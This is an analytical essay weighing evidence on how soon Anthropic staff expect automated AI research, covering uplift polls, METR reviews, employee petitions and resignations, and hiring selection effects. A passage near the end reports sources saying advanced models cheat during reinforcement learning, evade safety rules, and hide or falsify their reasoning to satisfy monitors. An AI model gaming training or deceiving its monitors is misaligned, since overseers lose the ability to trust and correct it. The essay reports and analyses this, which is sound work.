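Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed version of this argument in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after Anthropic first gave the fourfold figure in the system card for Mythos Preview, the long report on abilities and risks that the company publishes with a model. His main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the figure meant. It could mean that AI helped as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. It could also mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because people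 choose tasks that suit the tools they have.

Greenblatt thought the strong reading was very unlikely. He guessed about 1.55, and he suspected that employees who had thought about the question in detail would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

If the strong reading were right, his median for AI that automates coding would shorten from four years away to 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research from five years away to 2.5. Most of that change would come from learning that today's models were further along than he had realised. Uplift is therefore one of the few things that people with different timelines disagree about and could measure now.

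To get from uplift to progress, Greenblatt uses a rough formula:

speed of AI research = uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here both quantities are multiples of their old values. With the same computing power and an uplift of four, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. He thinks research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, and that the remaining third comes from spending more computing power on training, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). He isn't sure of the exponents. If the exponent on uplift were 0.3, which he finds somewhat plausible, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast; with 0.7, it would be about 2.1 times as fast.

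Anthropic itself expected much less acceleration from a given uplift. In the system card, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Under Greenblatt's formula, 5.3 would be enough, and an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. His formula gives Anthropic's answer only if the exponent on uplift is lowered to about 0.25, which makes researchers' time count for less than half as much as he assumes. Someone at Anthropic who believed the company's estimate could accept the fourfold figure and still not expect research to speed up dramatically any time soon.

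Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Greenblatt directly. A commenter on the post at Redwood Research pointed out that Jack Clark had told the podcaster Ezra Klein that better data on the acceleration was one of his priorities for the year. In the June essay, Clark and Marina Favaro addressed part of the complaint. They gave the number of people polled, explained which projects respondents were supposed to count and admitted that the figure was probably too high, but they didn't make clear which kind of uplift the respondents had in mind.

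#### A check from the amount of code

The June essay also reported that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, estimated what this implied for research output. He assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI and that AI had not helped with the other half. In the standard economic model he used, eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

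Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. It depends little on how easily code can replace other kinds of work, but more on whether the new code is worse than the old. When he assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, he got between 2.3 and 2.7. When he also assumed that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the estimate fell to around two. Researchers might also be writing code that contributes little, because having an AI write it is easy and fun.

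The table puts the three estimates through Greenblatt's formula, with computing power unchanged.

| Estimate for spring 2026 | Uplift | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess (Redwood Research) | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
| Central estimate from code (Kwa) | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Median in the staff poll (Anthropic) | 4 | 1.75 times |

All three are below two, so even the staff's estimate fits Anthropic's statement in the Mythos Preview card that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

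### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Since 2025, Anthropic has also asked small groups of staff whether a new model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The question mattered because models had nearly reached the top scores on most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the company's threshold.

Anthropic surveyed seven researchers for its September 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, and none thought the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. Five estimated that it raised their productivity by 15% to 40%, one estimated about 100%, and one gave no number.

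Two months later, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of two and a mean above three. A few users who reported much more uplift than the rest probably raised the mean. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 was still below its threshold for AI research.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one question was whether the model could become a "drop-in L4", meaning a replacement for an entry-level researcher, within the next three months with modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic concluded, mainly from this survey, that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate such a job.

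In April 2026 Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Four others gave the model an even chance of becoming one after three months of work on the software around it.

Going from none of seven to one of eighteen is not evidence that opinion had changed. If 35% of Anthropic's researchers had thought Sonnet 4.5 could replace a junior colleague, a random group of seven would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The survey on Mythos Preview is a little more informative, because if a quarter of the staff had thought the same of that model, a random group of eighteen would have included at most one of them only about 4% of the time. But the groups were probably not random. If they were made up of heavy users,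 who know the model best, they may have been more enthusiastic about it than other staff.

The wording changed too. Completely automating someone's work is a harder standard to meet than being a drop-in replacement, since a new employee also asks colleagues for help. The surveys on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also covered what three months of improvements might bring, while the question about Sonnet 4.5 covered only the model as it stood.

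In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that relied on the Opus 4.6 survey and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and the framing was flawed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could replace anyone. The poll of 130 staff suggests that AI was already speeding up research in this way in March.

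#### What the answers say about timelines

The only forecasts in these surveys covered the next three months. The four people who gave Mythos Preview an even chance thought a replacement for a junior researcher might be only months away, though such a model would still fall well short of automated AI R&D. The other 13 thought it less likely, but they could have expected the replacement in six months or in twenty years. Their answers are therefore consistent with any of the dates Kaplan, Mann and Clark have given, and with much later ones.

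The surveys are better evidence of disagreement. One person thought a milestone had already arrived, while 17 colleagues using the same model thought it hadn't. If staff disagree about a model they already use, they are unlikely to agree about models that nobody has trained yet. They also disagreed about code. Favaro and Clark wrote that the staff had no full consensus, but that many believed Claude's code had gone from worse than human code in late 2025 to roughly equal by mid-2026. The essay repeats this in large type, but leaves out the disagreement and presents that belief as fact.

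In the early weeks of Mythos Preview, several Anthropic staff said the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. Sometimes the model had very reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic only investigated positive claims, so it couldn't have found cases in which staff gave the model too little credit. But the findings suggest caution about surveys taken in the weeks before a release, when respondents have had little time to check what the model did.

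For some later models, Anthropic could rely on comparison with an earlier one. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

A junior researcher carries out experiments, but someone also has to decide which ones are worth doing. Anthropic tried to measure this judgment using records from January to March 2026 of its researchers using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

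The company searched each record for a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track, and found 129 such moments. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before the wrong turn and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

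With 129 cases, the 95% margin of error on the second figure is:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 129) ≈ 0.083

The true rate could therefore reasonably be anywhere from 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview and from 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5. These ranges overlap, but that does not mean the models might be equally good. If the two results came from separate samples, the 13-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it would probably be real but could be tiny. Both models faced the same 129 moments, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but the margin should be wider if many of those moments came from the same few researchers or projects.

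How Anthropic picked the cases matters more than the sampling error. It chose moments when the human had done badly, so Mythos Preview's 64% win rate does not show that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Opus 4.5 did no better than chance against choices that had already turned out to be poor.

Anthropic was open about this and ran a second test on 127 moments at which the human's next move had been strong. There the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview would win 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, and if *p* is the share of moments that are weak, it would win half of all decisions when:

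0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.50, which gives *p* ≈ 0.68

The model would match researchers overall only if they went wrong about two-thirds of the time. If they go wrong a fifth of the time, the model wins about 29% of the time. A model at that level is far from taking over the direction of research, but a tool that offers a better idea when its user is stuck is useful well before then.

The improvement matters for timelines because Clark's forecast depends on AI learning to make choices of this kind. Anthropic gave the test to nine models, the oldest being Claude 3 Haiku, so its results go back further than the two scores above. But these are small choices about what to try next in an investigation that a person had already decided to start.

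### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company wanted to show the public how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

For the first of these, it used a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. At AL0, the lowest level, people work without AI. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At AL5, the AI works entirely by itself.

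IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

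By these grades, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but two points are far too few to establish a growth curve. The odds of Claude leading a piece of work rose about 35-fold, from at most 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3. If the share followed the usual S-shaped curve for the spread of a technology, the odds would rise by the same factor over the next six months, and Claude would lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027. That would still not be automated AI R&D, because people supervise the work that Claude leads. The share that would count as automated AI R&D was zero in August, so there is no growth in it to extrapolate.

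The 26% is also hard to convert into uplift. Greenblatt had warned in the spring that AI might do 90% of the work while people spend most of their day learning enough about a project to tell the AI what to do, in which case the company would be much less than ten times as fast.

Claude also graded its own work, which could have inflated the figure if it was too generous. The same generosity should have raised February's figure too, but that figure was almost zero. The change over six months is therefore more trustworthy than the figure itself. The best check would be for people who did the work to grade a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

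The second set of figures shows that people look at very little of the agents' work. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those went to a human reviewer. These figures are relevant to Kaplan's worry about removing people from the process, because people had already handed most of the checking to machines while no research was fully autonomous. IT之家 does not suggest that too few transcripts reached a human reviewer, and most of what the agents do is presumably harmless.

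### Was research going twice as fast?

By August the company was close to the doubling of research speed that it had called far off in April. It said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of its August risk report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the confidential version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's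 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and confidential statements don't contradict each other, but the difference between them is a reason to be careful with any summary of what Anthropic believes. Someone who read only the public statement would think the company was sure the figure was below two, when it had real doubts.

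METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on about fifteen interviews with staff and partly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may therefore have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

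METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives that result for an uplift of about 3.5. This is close to the uplift of four that researchers reported in March, when he thought 1.55 more likely. The staff may have been less wrong than he believed, or they may have been wrong in March and Claude may have improved enough by October to make the figure roughly right. The formula's exponents are too uncertain to tell which.

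Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible reason because a list of the most effective research methods would be valuable to a competitor. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions. They also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. People at Anthropic who have seen everything may therefore have better evidence than the public and still disagree about what it means.

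### Three scenarios and no year

Favaro and Clark drew on the March poll, the code figures and the test of 129 moments to describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. More data and computing power might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Chips or electricity could also run short. Even then, they expected today's models to change the economy a great deal as more companies used them. They included this future "for completeness" and didn't think it likely, because no ability they could measure had yet stopped improving.

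In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed to this scenario, though they expected bottlenecks to hold it back somewhat. They had already seen one at Anthropic, where Claude was writing code faster than people could review it.

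They called the third, full recursive self-improvement, "plausible" if current trends continued and AI also developed the creativity behind major human discoveries. People would mostly oversee and check the AI's work, and the pace would depend on how much computing power the AI systems had and how efficiently they used it.

They gave no year for any of this. In the essay's illustrated history of work at Anthropic, the stage at which AI builds and trains new models by itself is dated "20XX?". Yet a month earlier, Clark had given at least a 60% chance that AI would do AI research without people by the end of 2028.

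The essay and the forecast are compatible, since a plausible future can also be 60% likely. They also make largely the same argument, that AI research is a long series of small improvements with a rare great idea, and that AI can automate most of it. But readers couldn't infer the 60% from the essay alone. They could take "plausible" to mean a 15% chance, a quarter of the probability that one of the essay's two authors gave.

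Clark's earlier forecast and the essay differ more on what a miss would mean. Clark had given up to a 40% chance of a miss in 2028 and said he would blame one on a fundamental deficiency in current technology. That would be close to a stall, which he and Favaro considered unlikely a month later. The essay's second scenario resolves the conflict because it allows a miss without a stall. AI could keep improving past 2028 and do nearly all of the research while people still chose the direction. Clark's explanation of a miss didn't allow for this outcome, which the essay treats as the most likely of its three scenarios.

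*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who saw "some marketing" in the essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs about what Anthropic thinks is likely". A specific date would have attracted more attention than "20XX?" did, which suggests that marketing was not the main aim.

Seventeen people, including Holden Karnofsky and Avital Balwit, commented on the essay before publication. An essay that so many colleagues review, and that appears under the company's name, will tend to leave out whatever they can't agree on. The essay gives no year, which might mean that they had different dates in mind. It might equally reflect ordinary caution about committing a company to a date. The statement that AI company employees signed a month later gives no year either.

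## Joint statements, resignations and anonymous accounts

### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, 533 Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They made up 47% of the 1,134 signatories that day, ahead of 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon rose to 1,171, and to roughly 1,400 by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. If Anthropic's share stayed the same, about 660 of its employees had signed by then.

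Besides Amodei, Kaplan, Clark, Mann and the other signers already named, the list includes Trenton Bricken, Sam Bowman, Jason Clinton and Marina Favaro.

There is no good public figure for Anthropic's headcount that month. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* and Ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* both put it at about 5,000 in June. Neither is a strong source, but if they are roughly right, about 11% of the staff signed by the end of the first day and perhaps 13% by September. The share of researchers and engineers who signed was probably higher, though recruiters and account executives signed too.

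#### What signing commits a person to

The statement gives no year. On timing, signers agree only that the leading AI companies believe they "could be" close to automating AI research. Signers also accept that there is a real risk of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it, and that the world may need the option to buy time.

Signing does not commit anyone to wanting a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help.

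Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Naming any year in the text would have lost signatures, because people who expect a later date would have found it alarmist and some who expect an earlier one would have found it complacent.

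Signing also took little courage at Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anyone who was still nervous could sign anonymously, as 267 people across all the companies did on the first day. A signature from Anthropic's staff is therefore weaker evidence of strong feeling than it would be if management had opposed the statement.

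#### Why a missing signature shows little

Nearly nine in ten Anthropic employees were not on the first day's list, but that doesn't show how many of them expect automated AI R&D to take a long time. In a company of 5,000, there would be 500 signatures if 60% of employees thought it was close and one in six of those signed, or if only 20% thought so and half of those signed.

People also have reasons for not signing that are unrelated to dates, such as being on holiday or distrusting the US government. An employee who expects automated AI R&D in 2027 might refuse because a slowdown could let China catch up, or because the request is too mild. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good if people did it carelessly. He signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned, but someone with the same worry could also have declined.

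### What signers wrote in their comments

Seventy people who signed on the first day left a public comment, including 22 from Anthropic. The comments are more useful than the signatures because the signers wrote them in their own words. Only two of the 22 Anthropic comments mention a future period of years.

One of those two is by an anonymous employee, who complains that politicians still suspect that AI's abilities are marketing. The employee writes that they don't realise people inside the companies are debating whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Counted from July 2026, that means mid-2028 or mid-2030, which fits Clark's forecast and Kaplan's range well. This is the most direct public statement by an Anthropic employee about the spread of opinion among colleagues. But it is one person's impression, and colleagues who expect the event in 2040,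 or never, may not take part in that debate.

The other is by Jeremy Hadfield, a member of the technical staff, who does not think AI capabilities are yet advancing at a dangerous pace. He thinks faster AI R&D "over the next couple years" could make the pace dangerous, and he wants the option to slow down in case people need it.

Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes that the models do more of the research each month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up the company's progress. He is "not sure if or where it tops out". Alex Cloud, a researcher who no longer writes his own code, expects the trend to continue, "possibly" until AI development needs almost no human input. Both describe something close to automated AI R&D, but neither gives a date for it.

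Some signers from other companies were more specific. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, expects superhuman AI in 3 to 10 years, or between 2029 and 2036. That wide range and Hadfield's view that the present pace is safe are both compatible with the statement. Jacob Coxon was also on the first day's list. Six weeks later, he resigned from Anthropic and said that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

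### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. South First's *AI could kill us all by the end of the decade* (2026) reproduces most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and transform any field overnight.

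In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

He thought many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. In his view, his colleagues at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He considered this a reckless gamble for a private company.

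Coxon's claim is about danger and only indirectly about timing. "Could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%, and "the people building AI" might mean nearly everyone at both companies or mainly the colleagues he talked to. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which is long enough to hear colleagues talk informally but too short to learn what several thousand of them think.

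Coxon's dates vary. He told the Wall Street Journal that some of the most aggressive timelines already looked plausible and that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Later, answering questions online, he said that something like Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, "could go live in the 2030s if we aren't careful", and that the scenario *AI 2027* is "on track so far". Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes both remarks. He also conceded that progress might plateau, though he thought only a few more steps remained.

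These statements can all be true, since people could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone. But nobody could score them as a forecast. His dates, like Mann's, may also partly reflect *AI 2027*.

#### Leaving and staying

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon, who had resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, recommended Coxon's posts and added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

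Coxon and his colleagues disagreed mostly about what to do. He said his specific disagreement with Anthropic's leaders was over whether the US and China could ever negotiate an alternative to their race. Marks stayed because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Someone could reasonably take either position whether they expected superintelligence in 2028 or in 2038, so the number of departures is weak evidence of how many staff have short timelines.

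Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier, in February 2026, said even less about dates. His letter said that humanity seemed to be approaching "a threshold where our wisdom must grow", which Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* found vague. If any employees leave because they find the company's expectations exaggerated, they seldom make the news, since a prediction that progress will take longer is not very newsworthy.

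Former employees can also be confident and wrong. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The story is second-hand and concerns one unnamed person at another company, but three years later Anthropic was still saying that it had not reached recursive self-improvement. Coxon gave up more than most former employees to make his case, resigning two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. This suggests he is sincere, but doesn't make his view about 2027 more likely to be right.

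### What "over 10%" covers

Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally thought it was ">10% within the next decade". This was the only probability in the exchange. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him in full.

The figure is Hubinger's own, although the sentence before it uses "we". It covers only the death of every human being, not a catastrophe with survivors or a future in which people live on under the control of AI. The period is most naturally read as the ten years to September 2036, whereas Coxon was writing about the end of this decade.

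News reports soon blurred the distinction between the next ten years and the current decade. The News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026) mentions the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, then says Hubinger put the probability of "that outcome" at over 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him accurately, but says in its opening sentence that all three researchers warned about "this decade". The difference is large. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about a third of it, roughly 3 percentage points, would fall before the end of 2029.

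The exchange makes more sense with the outcomes and periods side by side.

| Source of the claim | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI builders believe | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "Could" |
| Coxon, on his own view | Events slip beyond effective human control | By the end of 2027 | "Could" |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction or something similarly bad | "In the next few years" | "Could" |
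| Hubinger, on his own view | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Anonymous signer, on the debate inside AI companies | AI advances itself beyond human control | Two years or four, from July 2026 | None given |

#### From a danger estimate to a timeline

A probability of extinction combines a forecast about timing with a judgement about danger:

P(AI kills everyone by 2036) = P(AI able to do so exists by 2036) × P(it does so by 2036, if it exists)

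Suppose one person thinks such AI has a 90% chance of existing by 2036 and, if it does, a 12% chance of killing everyone by then, which gives a combined probability of 10.8%. Another person thinks such AI has only a 20% chance of existing by 2036 but would be very hard to control, with a 55% chance of disaster, which gives 11%. Either could have written Hubinger's post, though only the first expects such AI by 2036.

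Since neither factor can be more than 100%, Hubinger's figure strictly implies only that he gives AI capable of killing everyone more than a 10% chance of existing by 2036. It also suggests that he doesn't regard superintelligence as a problem for the second half of the century, but earlier statements by Kaplan, Clark and Carlini imply much more about timing.

According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger rates the risk from today's models as low but fears future systems that improve themselves. He admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. That probably affects his estimate of the danger more than his timeline. An employee who became more optimistic about alignment research could halve their estimate of the danger without changing when they expect such systems to arrive.

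The same mixture of factors makes his figure hard to compare with others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, calls it close to the typical answer, 10%, in a 2022 survey that asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about losing control of AI. But the survey counted both extinction and equally severe outcomes, so the two numbers measure different things.

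#### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, this pattern is better evidence than another individual's fear, because senior researchers usually know more about unreleased models and the company's plans. But they have also spent longer among people who worry about AI, and many joined when Anthropic was smaller and safety was a larger part of its work.

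In November, several employees of leading AI companies gave nearly the opposite impression, telling Axios that they thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees may have worked at OpenAI, or may have meant executives who run the business rather than the research, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Neither account includes any numbers. Anthropic could settle the question for its own staff with an anonymous poll that recorded each respondent's seniority.

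Anthropic writes differently for different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's October share filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, a month after its head of alignment science put the chance of extinction above 10%. Lawyers write such filings so that a company can defend every sentence, and the filings are no better than a petition as a guide to what employees expect.

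### Axios's account of the unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. She based this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

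The sources gave her two main technical reasons. More capable models are better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including ways around their safety rules, and they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Anthropic did not deny that its staff had these doubts. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson cited delays in the pretraining of a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

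Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, and it makes invention or one person's grudge an unlikely explanation. But the group is still small and self-selected, and a worried employee has a stronger reason to talk to a reporter than a colleague who thinks the release process is working. Mills does not say how many of the sources work at Anthropic, and she also spoke to people outside both companies. If ten were Anthropic employees, they would be 0.2% of the staff. "Many employees" is the sources' description of their colleagues, and several sources may have been describing the same meeting or Slack argument.

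#### What the account implies about timelines

None of the sources gave a date. Mills writes that the internal models were not yet far better than people in virtually every field, so as of November 2026 even staff who were shocked by recent breakthroughs were not claiming that either company had superintelligence.

The account does suggest that public models are a poor guide to what staff have seen. Kaplan's figures for an unreleased Anthropic model, published ten days later, support this. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a company kept that pace for a year without releasing a better model, its internal models would end the year with a time horizon about ten times as long as outsiders could measure. An employee who forecasts an earlier date than an outside forecaster might therefore be reasoning the same way from newer evidence.

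Withholding a model from customers would delay AI doing most office work, because customers couldn't use it. Automated AI R&D might still arrive on the same date or even earlier, because Anthropic could use the model for its own research and run experiments on the chips that would have served customers. Some of the sources, the employees most alarmed by the current pace, wanted the companies to stop training new models instead. That would delay both events and make these employees' own forecasts wrong.

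### Staff who think the alarm is overdone

It is hard to find Anthropic employees saying publicly that the fear or the dates are exaggerated. Hadfield's comment is the clearest example, though even he signed the statement. Joseph's uncertainty about where progress will level off is a milder one. In an internal survey that Futurism quotes, one employee expected AI to "end up doing everything" but only "in the long term", which suggests a date later than 2028.

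Coxon, the best-known employee to leave Anthropic alarmed about AI, told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He also thought that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He did not think his colleagues exaggerated the danger from AI.

The open disagreement came from outside Anthropic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop". Both were talking about danger, and neither was arguing that powerful AI will take longer than Anthropic's staff expect.

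Few Anthropic employees have posted sceptical views, which probably means that few dismiss the danger completely. It is much weaker evidence that nearly all of them expect automated AI R&D by 2030, because employees who expect it later have less reason to publish their forecasts. Doing so was also harder in September 2026. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had just said that Anthropic should have to pause its share offering until someone could investigate Coxon's claims, so a researcher who posted that week that there was plenty of time would have appeared to be defending the share price.

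## How hiring, mission and money select the workforce

Few Anthropic employees say publicly that automated AI R&D is a long way off. Staff may have seen unreleased models and know something outsiders don't. People who already expected automated R&D soon may also have wanted to work there, and the company may have preferred to hire them. Both explanations would produce the same signatures on a petition and much the same answers in a staff poll.

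### How a company comes to share a view

Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world is more likely to apply to a company that says so on its careers page. Interviewers tend to like candidates who see the problem as they do. After joining, people hear the same arguments every day from colleagues they respect, and those who stay unconvinced may get tired of arguing and leave.

Pay in shares also selects for people who expect the shares to rise. If Anthropic offers shares it values at $1 million and a rival offers $2 million in cash, a researcher who expects the shares to rise tenfold will take the shares, and one who thinks AI is a bubble will take the cash. Something like this happened in 2025, when Amodei would not match the salaries that Mark Zuckerberg was offering, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The effect has probably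 weakened since November 2026, because the shares now have a market price that a sceptic can count on too.

Hiring, mission and money can all lead a company's staff to share a view without anyone learning anything about AI. But staff also use models months before the public does and see results that the company keeps private, and forecasts based on that information deserve extra weight.

Selection alone can produce a large majority. Suppose 20% of qualified researchers expect automated AI R&D by 2030, and these believers are ten times as likely as the others to end up at the company. Their share of the staff is then:

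(0.20 × 10) / (0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 1) = 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.8) ≈ 71%

Suppose 200 of 1,000 qualified researchers expect automated AI R&D by 2030. If 20 of those 200 join Anthropic, along with 8 of the other 800, a poll would find that most of the staff expect it by 2030, even though nobody has learned anything new. An outsider should give that result no more weight than the original 20%.

Modest preferences at each stage of hiring can multiply to a factor of ten. If believers are 2.5 times as likely to apply, twice as likely to get an offer and twice as likely to accept it, they are ten times as likely to join (2.5 × 2 × 2 = 10). With a total factor of only three, believers would make up 43% of the staff.

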